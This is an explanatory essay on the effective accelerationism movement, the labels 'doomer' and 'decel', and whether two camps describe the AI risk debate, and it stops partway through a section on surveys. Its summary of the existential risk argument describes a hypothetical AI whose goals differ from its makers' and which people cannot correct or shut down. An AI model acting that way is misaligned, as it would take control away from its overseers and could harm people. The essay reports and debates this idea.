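# Accelerationists and "doomers": how a two-camp framing affected the debate about AI risk

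## The two camps and how their quarrel began

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack," is an online movement whose members want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in May 2022, and from the start its founders treated people who work on AI safety as opponents. AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. E/acc supporters called the people who work on it "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). By the end of 2023, a US cabinet secretary had rejected the movement by name, and much of the press was describing the AI risk debate as a fight between two camps.

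### The worry before 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" twenty years before e/acc existed. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named machine intelligence among the coming technologies that might determine "whether we will have a future at all." His definition covers extinction and any other disaster that would "permanently and drastically curtail" what intelligent life from Earth could become. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of the second kind in its reference entry *Existential risk*.

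The argument for putting AI on that list starts with companies such as OpenAI, which are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks. If one of them succeeds, the system might be far better than people at planning and engineering, and its goals might differ from what its makers intended, because nobody yet knows how to specify or check such goals reliably. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off, and it could harm them for being in its way, even if it had no hatred of them. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who gives money to AI safety, told The Free Press in December 2023, "Whatever goal it has, if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you." Critics dispute each step of this argument, starting with whether such a system is anywhere near.

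People who take the argument seriously often give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. Such estimates are hard to compare because some people count only extinction and others include a lasting loss of control or some lesser disaster.

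Before 2022, most of this discussion took place in two overlapping communities. One was the rationalists, an internet community whose members try to reason carefully and correct for cognitive bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of their central figures, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. The forum LessWrong grew out of that blog, and long posts about AI risk became a regular feature there.

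Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Its members compare causes that most donors never think of comparing, such as malaria in Africa and factory farming. Many of them also hold that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now. On that view, extinction would be about the worst thing that could happen, and preventing it would be a very good use of money. EA has funded and staffed much AI safety work for that reason. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account, argues that the method lets a person justify almost anything. Critics could also point to the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury convicted of fraud in November 2023.

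The technology industry was quite happy to tolerate worries about AI safety. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, says wealthy entrepreneurs supported the field the way a financier might support the arts, without engaging with it very seriously. That became harder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when the niche worry came to concern a product that millions of people were using.

### A joke label and what it stood for

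The first posts about "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) came about six months before ChatGPT, so the movement cannot have started as a reaction to it. In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced the movement and invited readers to join. Several asked in reply what it was. The New Atlantis reports that the account's author later conceded the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost," a deliberately unserious provocation.

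The name "effective accelerationism" was a jab at effective altruism (EA). "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Beff Jezos said in a live audio conversation in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The word "accelerationism" came from an older body of thought, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, about capitalism and technology intensifying until they transform society. A co-founder who posted as bayeslord added that the group had put a joke label on beliefs many people in technology already held, and that the label then went viral.

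Guillaume Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account. He is a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up designing AI hardware. Few people knew he was behind the account until Forbes identified him in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding the same month. For the account's first year and a half, most readers could not have known that its author had a commercial stake in fast AI development.

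Verdon, writing as Beff, set out the core claims of e/acc in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues that physics favors arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and that this tendency produced life, intelligence and civilization. In his view, markets carry the tendency further because many competing firms adapt to new conditions better than any central planner, so heavy regulation slows civilization down. He concludes that people should speed up the process, including the development of AI. The resulting minds don't have to be human, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate," and Verdon expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms in order to spread to the stars.

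The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do. A reader commenting under the essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the patient's decaying body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. The claim about markets does not depend on the physics, though, and many people who have no view about thermodynamics hold it.

A political fear also lay behind the jokes. Bayeslord said in the 2023 conversation that a 2019 paper by Bostrom had unsettled him. He read it as recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government to protect civilization from dangerous inventions, at a time when Bankman-Fried and others with similar views were gaining money and influence. On that reading, the danger to worry about was that a small group would use AI risk as a reason to control everyone else. According to The New Atlantis,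 both founders also said repeatedly that they supported work on making AI systems behave as intended.

### Why it happened on Twitter

Tech Twitter is the loose network of founders, investors, engineers and researchers who argue about technology on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in 2023. Reporters who cover the industry read it too. An anonymous user with a good joke could therefore reach people who decide what companies build, without needing an editor or a conference invitation.

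In the 2023 transcript, Bayeslord recalled starting out with five or ten people in a Twitter audio room at three or four in the morning. Marc Andreessen was now in the room. He had co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter. Andreessen made his own case for faster growth, said the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon answered. By December 2023, according to The Free Press, some of these conversations drew as many as 10,000 listeners. Founders and investors, including Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were adding "e/acc" to their display names.

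The medium also suited the founders' way of arguing. Bayeslord, one of the founders, said that they were busy and did not want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals," so they posted short principles and hinted at the rest. He thought this vagueness had helped the movement survive because it gave critics less to attack. His explanation is relevant to whether e/acc invited debate or avoided it.

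Some people in the audience did not find it funny. The New Atlantis reports that in March 2023 the musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told the founders in another Twitter conversation that "powerful people are watching this." She warned them that they were frightening people at non-profits into pressing for regulation.

### The autumn of 2023

By then the safety side had gone public on a large scale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky went further in TIME magazine, writing that governments might have to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In May the Center for AI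 Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The heads of the companies building the technology signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei.

At this stage reporters still saw more than two sides. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published in the week after the pause letter, described several groups with different and sometimes competing aims. Two events that autumn made it easier to portray the debate as a dispute between two camps.

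The first was an essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, in which Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that growth is behind everything good. Much of the essay is a fairly conventional defense of markets, but its argument about AI is harsher. Andreessen wrote that AI will save lives, that slowing it will therefore cause deaths, and that deaths which an earlier AI would have prevented are "a form of murder." Under the heading "The Enemy" he listed names for a campaign against technology, starting with "existential risk" and "sustainability" and later including "tech ethics" and "risk management."

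Andreessen did say that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people. But he had just told readers who wanted AI to slow down that this amounted to killing someone. He also counted the harm from delay without estimating the harm from haste. If AI might cure diseases and might also kill everyone, both delay and haste could cause deaths, and a person has to estimate the harm from both before calling either one murder. He closed with an alphabetical list of "patron saints" on which @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord appear above Adam Smith because the @ sign sorts first.

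A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a non-profit board still governed the company. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no further detail. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours and announced it on X (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. By 21 November the company had decided to take both men back, and most of the directors who had fired Altman lost their seats.

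The board explained so little that other people supplied their own explanations. The Free Press presented the crisis as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future," with effective altruists against e/acc, and concluded that the e/accs were now in control. Its main evidence was that two of the directors supported EA and that an unnamed source said almost all the protesting employees were of the e/acc mindset. *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, a CNBC story published by NBC Chicago, also placed the boardroom fight within a debate between e/acc and "decels."

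Later evidence mostly goes against this reading. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the decision arose from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and wrote the summary, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But board members who voted to fire Altman have since given similar accounts in court. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company, the former director Helen Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted with her, confirmed writing a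 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying."

Safety concerns may have played some part in the firing, since directors responsible for a mission like OpenAI's have a special reason to object when a chief executive resists oversight. But nothing in this testimony shows that the firing was a battle between EA and e/acc. Altman, the supposed champion of the accelerationists, had signed the extinction statement six months earlier and did not call himself e/acc. The two-camp account was circulating several months before the review and more than two years before the testimony.

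### Timeline

- 2002: Bostrom publishes the paper that introduces the term "existential risk."
- 2005: The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to the dangers of AI.
- May 2022: Beff Jezos announces effective accelerationism on Twitter.
- July 2022: Beff Jezos and bayeslord publish the movement's principles.
- October 2022: Musk buys Twitter.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
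- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto."
- 30 October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI safety and security.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman.
- 21 November 2023: OpenAI decides to rehire Altman.
- 1 December 2023: Forbes identifies Verdon as Beff Jezos.
- December 2023: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo says the US cannot embrace "effective acceleration" with AI.
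- March 2024: WilmerHale completes its review of the firing.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election, and some technology executives welcome the result in e/acc terms.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- May 2026: Toner, Sutskever and Altman testify in Musk's lawsuit.
- September to December 2026: The argument over slowing AI becomes a national political fight in the United States.

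A joke among a handful of people on Twitter supplied much of the vocabulary for the public argument about whether AI might lead to disaster. Did presenting that argument as accelerationists against doomers polarize it? Did the fighting crowd out discussion of the actual claims, or did it mainly bring both sides an audience they would not otherwise have had?

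## What "doomer," "decel" and "e/acc" mean and what the labels do

In arguments about AI, a "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well lead to catastrophe, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow or regulate its development. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism and can mean either the movement or one of its supporters. People use all three words loosely, and "doomer" and "decel" are usually insults.

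### Where the words came from

The word "doomer" predates the debate over AI. In the 2000s, people used it on internet forums about peak oil, the moment when world oil production would start to decline for good. The doomers there expected society to collapse afterwards, and some called themselves that. One of them, a Canadian named Paul Chefurka, ran a website that encouraged readers to modify their homes for the apocalypse and to consider not having children.

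In September 2018 a cartoon doomer appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. He was a man in his twenties who had given up on life, usually drawn with a dark beanie and a cigarette. 4chan users drew several cartoons like this to mock types of people, with names that rhymed with "boomer." The word reached a wider public in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, later complained that "doomist" writing about the climate leads to the same inaction as denial.

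That complaint doesn't carry over well to AI. Many of the people accelerationists call doomers campaign for a pause or for regulation, which they would have no reason to do if they thought an AI catastrophe was certain. Even Yudkowsky, among the gloomiest of them, thinks it is worth trying to prevent the disaster he expects. But someone who knows the word from the cartoon or from climate politics could easily assume that an AI doomer has given up too.

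Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel, or decelerationist, as someone who believes AI and other new technologies are advancing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and who wants to slow progress. The definition doesn't mark the word as an insult, but on Twitter it was harsher than "doomer." Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI news and takes existential risk seriously, thought in December 2023 that accelerationists were turning to "decel" because "doomer" was no longer enough of a slur.

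The sound of "decel" may have helped, because it ends like "incel," the name for an online subculture of men who blame women or society for their lack of a sex life. According to Wiktionary's *-cel*, internet users took the ending from incel slang and jokingly attached it to other words, such as "wordcel" for someone with strong verbal skills. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* reports that by December 2023 people were also saying "safetycel" for anyone who wanted a safety-first approach to technology. The "-cel" in "safetycel" doesn't come from shortening a longer word, as it does in "decel," so the mockery is clear.

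"E/acc" has a different history because the movement's founders invented the label for themselves. According to Cambridge Dictionary, members want new technologies to develop "without any restrictions." Supporters put the term in their Twitter bios or after their names, and Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants, each representing slightly different beliefs. Other users found this funny, and one called the labels "pronouns for tech people."

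### Choosing a label and being given one

People who choose their own label can pick a flattering one and drop it when they tire of it. Citation Needed points out that hardly anyone would object to being effective, so both "effective altruism" and "effective accelerationism" let supporters present themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared such labels to naming one's college in a social media profile. Thelot also thought "e/acc" appealed to people in technology because it made them feel that they were doing good and had a common enemy.

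People called "doomers" or "decels" have much less control over the label. Opponents decide who counts, and a person who objects can't stop others from using the word. In a sentence that Cambridge Dictionary uses as an example, TechCrunch applied "decels" to Musk and the other signers of the 2023 pause letter, even though it went on to explain that decels still favor building new AI and "just want to be more careful about it."

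"Doomer" is both an imposed label and a chosen one, though. In a 2023 discussion of the word on LessWrong, some members knew it only as a Twitter insult. One member replied that people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, commonly used it among themselves, often without meaning it as an insult. Some safety advocates have since adopted the word proudly.

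### The case against saying "doomer"

That LessWrong discussion began with a post arguing that people should avoid the word "doomer" because it makes a belief sound like a lasting trait. Someone who thinks, on the evidence so far, that AI will probably kill everyone may think otherwise next year. According to the post, the label also divides people into doomers and non-doomers, and each group can then start to think of the other as bad.

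The LessWrong author then drew on an essay by Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, who argued that discussions of politics and religion go badly because those subjects are part of people's identity, and people can't argue fruitfully about their identity. The author applied this to AI in two ways. Labels shift a debate toward who is speaking, because people find it easier to dismiss a person than an argument. And people whose friends all share a label risk standing out if they change their minds. The author concluded that "doomer" makes people think less clearly about AI, and suggested saying exactly what one means, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom." The longer phrase might even help by discouraging people from talking about each other instead of the evidence.

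The claim that the label creates an identity is weaker for "doomer" than for "e/acc." Most people called doomers had not adopted the name, and people don't readily build an identity around an insult they reject. The label probably had more effect on the people using it, by giving them a group to oppose. The author also admitted to reacting with surprise to someone's p(doom) in a way that pressured them to conform, so a number was enough to create that pressure. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, another essay from the same community, likewise says that "p(doom)" has become a shibboleth, a word that group members use to recognize each other. Unlike most people called doomers, e/acc supporters displayed their allegiance next to their names. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, said the committed ones tied their identities very strongly to being "builders"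 or founders.

Graham's claim about identity is plausible, but it rests on his observation of arguments, not on an experiment. He also allowed that some people can discuss politics usefully, so identity may make a bad argument more likely but not certain. One commenter on LessWrong accepted that the debate had become tribal but blamed the design of social media, where people share posts with their own followers. On that view, giving up a single word would have a negligible effect. Both explanations could be right, because short insults spread well on such platforms. Neither the author nor the commenter offered data on how much the word itself mattered.

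The most practical objection was that people need a short name for the group. A critic of the safety movement pointed out that its members were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, so others were bound to talk about them. According to the critic, they used to call themselves the "AI safety community," but Yudkowsky decided that "AI safety" covered too much other work and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. Few people adopted it. The critic felt that the only names left were either inaccurate or rude, and chose a rude one. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was wrong about "AI safety," because the work he wanted to exclude was usually called "AI ethics."

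This explains why "doomer" survived better than it justifies using the word. The author had offered "AI pessimist" as a substitute, and the critic thought it wasn't terrible. But it would also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the AI industry who are pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of the idea that it might kill everyone. Another commenter proposed "MIRI-style pessimist," after Yudkowsky's institute. The author liked that, although it leaves out most people who worry about AI for other reasons. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the same institute, later suggested a set of terms based on p(doom), from "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2% to "AGI-grim" above 80%. None of these replaced "doomer." *Stop talking about p(doom)* explains this kind of failure by arguing that a pithy insult will catch on more easily than a complicated phrase.

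"Doomer" might become less insulting if enough people adopted it. The author mentioned "Rats," a nickname for rationalists that may have begun as an insult and no longer carries much malice. But the author thought adopting the label would leave the main problem in place, and this seems right. A person can change their mind about AI many times and still be a rationalist, whereas "doomer" describes someone by their forecast. A forecast is supposed to change when the evidence does, and that is harder for someone who has made it part of their identity, even if they adopted the label gladly.

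### Who counts as a doomer?

The same author had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party what they thought. Some agreed. Others counted anyone who considered AI risk a big problem, even with a p(doom) as low as 5%. A third answer was that the word referred only to a particular cluster of researchers around Yudkowsky's institute. So few answers can't show how common each meaning is, but they do show that people who use the word may not mean the same group.

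Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% makes him a doomer under the 5% definition but not under the other two. That broad definition would also cover many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, including several of the accelerationists' supposed allies in the industry.

Some people use "doomer" for a bundle of beliefs. A commenter on the LessWrong post took it to mean someone with a high p(doom) who also expected AI to become very dangerous before it had changed the world much, and who expected powerful AI systems to behave as highly rational agents. A person could hold any one of these views without the others. The word also blurs a forecast with a policy, since people who agree on how likely AI is to cause extinction can disagree about whether to stop building it.

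By 2026 the term "doomer" had spread to purely economic forecasts. In February the firm Citrini Research published a fictional report dated June 2028, describing 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in the US stock market after AI had badly weakened the consumer economy. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* responded to it under the line "Doomerism is bad for the skin." A recession of that size would be terrible, but it is a separate concern from human extinction, and evidence against one doesn't rule out the other.

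### What do e/acc supporters believe?

"E/acc" covers an even odder mixture of views. *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023), an article in the magazine Dazed, distinguished supporters who want AI to end scarcity and reduce suffering from a much smaller number who want to build superior beings to replace humanity. The LessWrong post *what is up with e acc* (2026) reported that some supporters seem to hope an incredibly powerful AI will destroy humanity because the AI is better, while others seem to think AI is safe because it will be unimpressive or slow to develop. One reader asked for an example of anyone in the movement making the second claim, so it may be rarer than the post suggests.

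Readers who replied to *what is up with e acc* described several more versions, some of which they held themselves. The main ones differ over why AI should go faster and over what might happen to people:

| Reason for going faster | View of the danger to humanity |
|---|---|
| Intelligence should keep growing, in whatever form | Human survival is not essential |
| AI will bring cures and prosperity sooner | AI is very unlikely to turn on people |
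| Regulation would concentrate power over AI | The people in control are a bigger threat than the AI |
| Safety measures won't work, so people may as well get the benefits | The danger may be high, but nobody can reduce it |

Someone in the last row could have a p(doom) of 80% and still want AI as fast as possible, which would make them a doomer by the strictest numerical definition and an accelerationist by policy. Someone in the first row and someone in the second might vote the same way on a bill, even though the outcome the first hopes for would horrify the second.

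Mowshowitz wrote in December 2023 that, according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of the people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed what he took to be Verdon's position, that building advanced AI would probably kill everyone and that this would be good. He gave no sample size or question wording, so the 15% is best read as a rough guess. A low figure is believable, since Waite also describes the view as rare, and Beff wrote in the 2022 principles only that "parts of e/acc" consider themselves post-humanists.

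Whether Verdon holds the position is less clear than Mowshowitz thought. According to a defense that circulated on LessWrong, Verdon expected markets to keep AI from killing people, because a world without people would be worth less. He would be glad for AI to survive if an asteroid wiped out humanity, but that is different from wanting AI to kill people. The 2022 principles don't settle the matter. They call attachment to the human form "overly restrictive" but don't address what should happen to people alive at the time.

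The safety movement isn't uniform either. *what is up with e acc* acknowledges that it includes both people who want to stop AI and people who want Anthropic to win the race. The post goes further about e/acc, suggesting that it probably "barely exists" as a movement. Several replies agreed, and one called it "a brief meme, which died." As evidence, a reader said the large e/acc meetups in London had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Others disagreed and said they knew many supporters on X who didn't always use the label, or that plenty of people in technology held the view without calling themselves anything. These accounts are all anecdotal, but they are compatible if the label became less popular while support for faster AI continued.

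### "Accelerationist or doomer?"

Mowshowitz argued that asking whether someone is an accelerationist or a "doomer" is "super strong evidence" that the asker takes the full accelerationist position, because anyone else would ask a better question. Accelerationists chose a name they liked for themselves and an insulting one for everyone else. Someone who wants companies to test dangerous models before release, but otherwise wants them to hurry, must either accept the insult or join a movement that opposes the tests. Replacing "doomer" with "decel" makes the question more loaded, since few people in Silicon Valley would want to be called a decel.

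This was probably a good rule for Twitter quarrels in late 2023, but it works less well for journalists, who can use the accelerationists' categories without sharing their conclusions. Waite's headline set doomers against accelerationists as "two tribes," but the article said that most people were somewhere in the middle, and it ended with a hope for regulation and international safety deals. *what is up with e acc* suggests that reporters want two sides because they need an opponent of AI safety for balance, and because a colorful e/acc supporter makes a better story than an OpenAI employee who has heard of the risk but hasn't yet thought about it.

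Mowshowitz also expected the question to backfire outside technology circles. He estimated that the people accelerationists were calling decels were more pro-technology than at least 95% of the public. If accelerationists drove these people away and took the fight into national politics, they would face opponents who liked technology much less.

Where people stand affects how they label others. In August 2025, *polls on de accelerating ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that people at each end of the argument had been placing effective altruists at the opposite end. The post offered a scale with 21 positions instead, starting with subsidies and no regulation for superintelligence everywhere. The author doubted that any single ordering would make sense to everyone and told readers they might need to average several answers to find their place.

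### Emmett Shear

Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, applied both labels to himself in a Twitter post on 25 August 2023. He wrote that he was a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level general AI. Three months later he served as interim chief executive of OpenAI for the few days between Altman's firing and return.

Shear describes himself as a doomer, but he doesn't fit Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a decel, which requires alarm about AI "and other new technologies." Nor does he fit its definition of e/acc, because he wants at least one restriction. An e/acc supporter could fairly reply that Shear's exception for AI is what matters, since the movement's principles are largely about creating new kinds of intelligence. But in that case "doomer" describes only his view of one technology. Mowshowitz complained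 that the investor Vinod Khosla had missed this point about him and Yudkowsky. Both of them, like Khosla, strongly favor nuclear power and most other technologies.

Dazed printed Shear's tweet in full during the OpenAI crisis. In the rest of the article, Waite mentioned only that Shear had called himself a doomer, and used this to help explain the supposed battle inside the company.

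## Whether two camps describe the actual disagreement

Emmett Shear could call himself both a doomer and nearly e/acc because the labels concern different questions. Whether two camps describe the disagreement over AI therefore depends on whether one counts positions, clusters of positions, or sides in a decision. There are many possible positions, but they may form a few clusters, since people who hold one belief about AI tend to hold certain others. A decision, such as a vote on a bill, may have only two sides, whatever people's reasons for joining them.

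The two-camp framing is accurate only if the same people end up on the same side from one question to the next. Five yes-or-no questions about AI allow 32 combinations of answers. If people who say yes to one question nearly always say yes to the other four, almost everyone will fall into one of two clusters. If the answers are unrelated, there won't be any clusters. A vote on a single bill could split people in two in either case, so it can't show whether there are two camps.

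### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A LessWrong member who listened thought that LeCun and Mitchell both argued well, but found their arguments hard to reconcile with each other.

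This listener's explanation, in *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, was that LeCun and Mitchell came from different camps. LeCun was a "booster," who expected AI to do enormous good and saw its dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell was a "realist," who doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and worried more about job losses and disinformation. Only the "doomer" team of Bengio and Tegmark argued from a single point of view.

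The author then imagined how the three groups would answer other questions, including one about the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft:

| Question | Doomers | Boosters | Realists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose an existential threat? | Yes | No | No |
| Is over-regulation a bigger danger than under-regulation? | No | Yes | No |
| Is something like AGI likely within five years? | Yes | Yes | No |
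| Is the draft AI Act a good start? | No, it misses the main risk | No, it will stifle innovation | Yes |

With three groups and a yes-or-no question, at least two groups have to agree, so the alliances alone prove little. But the group that disagrees with the other two changes from row to row, and two fixed camps couldn't produce that pattern. The answers are one person's guesses about well-known people, though, and a survey might have found a messier pattern.

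One reader of the post thought people differed along several scales, including how dangerous AI is, how much to worry about powerful people using it, and how hard the danger is to fix. Bengio worries about both extinction and powerful people using AI, while Yudkowsky worries enormously about the first but seemed to this reader fairly relaxed about the second. The author agreed that the post should have distinguished positions from people, having since heard Mitchell acknowledge in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority.

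The realists don't seem to be one group either. The author put Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford there because they fear what large technology companies will do with AI, and Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind because they fear what China will do with it. People with these two fears could easily want opposite things from an American regulator. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), published a few months after the debate, also identified three groups. Three is probably the fewest groups that can explain the Munk Debate, but there is no reason to think it is the right number for everything else.

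### Ethics, safety and the factions of 2026

The AI debate was also divided into camps other than accelerationists and doomers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) is mainly about a supposed conflict between AI ethics and AI safety. In the stereotype, ethics researchers care about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, and see safety researchers as distracted by science fiction. Safety researchers, in the same stereotype, care about extinction and think ethics researchers are busy with minor problems while ignoring a catastrophe.

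Bristow and colleagues found some real differences between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI systems they can't control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ, as safety work tends to aim to benefit the most people, including future generations, and ethics work prioritizes people who already bear the worst burdens. But both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations.

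The ethics-versus-safety framing leaves out accelerationists, and the accelerationist-versus-doomer framing leaves out ethics researchers. Someone who learned about the debate from e/acc posts might not realize that some of the harshest critics of "doomers" wanted more regulation of AI companies. In a short summary of the paper, Bristow and colleagues wrote that its general lessons also apply to tensions between e/acc and more cautious views.

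Bristow and colleagues also listed issues that cut across the camps. People who agree about extinction may disagree about whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, whether a few companies are gaining too much power, or whether a global race to build advanced AI leaves anyone much choice. This is good evidence that many positions exist, but weaker evidence of how many people hold the mixed ones, because Bristow and colleagues argued from articles, blogs and social media posts, and knew of no comprehensive attempt to map the range of opinion.

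By 2026 the main arguments had moved into electoral politics, and the number of groups had grown. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute that was updated just after the November midterm elections, described six:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law to override state rules.
- AI Safety wants binding rules for the leading laboratories because advanced AI could be catastrophic.
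- AI Ethics concentrates on bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists object to who controls AI more than to the technology.
- MAGA Populists are supporters of Donald Trump's movement who distrust big technology companies.
- Pragmatists mostly work on the text of bills.

A tracker run by the publication Transformer sorts AI-focused political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," labels that Gage complained "hide the factions." Pro-safety committees spent $44.4 million, and pro-innovation committees spent $27.9 million. The pro-safety total combines money from groups that disagree with each other. Some came from a network funded largely by Anthropic, and some from AI Populist groups, one of which said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic."

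The factions use the word "safety" differently. According to an earlier edition of Gage's guide, it can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, and the Tech Right sees it as a cover for companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. Members of the same faction also disagree, as those in the safety movement do over Anthropic.

Gage's count of six factions is partly a matter of judgment. Gage sorted organizations and politicians by belief, money and policy, and another analyst could reasonably merge the two populist groups or split the safety faction. But reducing the six to accelerationists and doomers would take a lot of merging, and would put some opponents of AI companies in the same camp as the head of an AI company.

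### Where does Dario Amodei belong?

In September 2026 the news agency AFP published a guide to the "warring camps" of AI. The version on the South African site eNCA, *Doomers and boosters* (2026), lists Amodei among the doomers, as the best representative of those inside the industry. It also says that he co-founded Anthropic, "a major AI giant," and that critics call his position hypocritical because the company itself releases cutting-edge technology.

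AFP has a reason to place Amodei in the doomer camp, since his p(doom) is fairly high. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a group that supports binding rules for leading laboratories, according to Gage. Amodei would probably side with the people accelerationists call doomers on a bill to require safety tests. But he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether companies should keep building more powerful systems at all. Yudkowsky wants them to stop, and Amodei runs a company that builds them.

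Anthropic is so divisive among people who worry about AI because someone can accept Amodei's estimate of the danger and still think he is making it worse. Gage's earlier edition described the company as a "hypocrite to some, best hope to others." The usual defense of Anthropic is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is better off with careful companies at the front. The strength of this argument depends on whether such a company makes its rivals more careful or just speeds up the race.

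AFP's treatment of Sam Altman makes its classification look even weaker. The agency put OpenAI in a third group, for companies "proceeding with caution", because it talks about the dangers of AI "while still accelerating." That description also fits Anthropic quite well. Altman and Anthropic's Amodei both signed the 2023 extinction statement, and their companies compete to build the most capable systems. AFP could reasonably say that Amodei warns more insistently and wants stricter rules, but its guide treats this difference of degree as a division between camps.

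A reader of the three-sided LessWrong post had noticed this gap in 2023. The post had no place for Altman, Amodei or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who all publicly worried about existential risk but were enthusiastic about developing AI. The reader thought their position was easily the most confusing for the public, because it "just sounds really insane" to say something is so dangerous and then build it quickly. The author agreed that the group was missing and considered adding a second kind of booster, who thinks the risk is real but expects to solve it.

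### What surveys and tweets suggest about clusters

Some of the best evidence for two camps comes from a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship that supported the survey.

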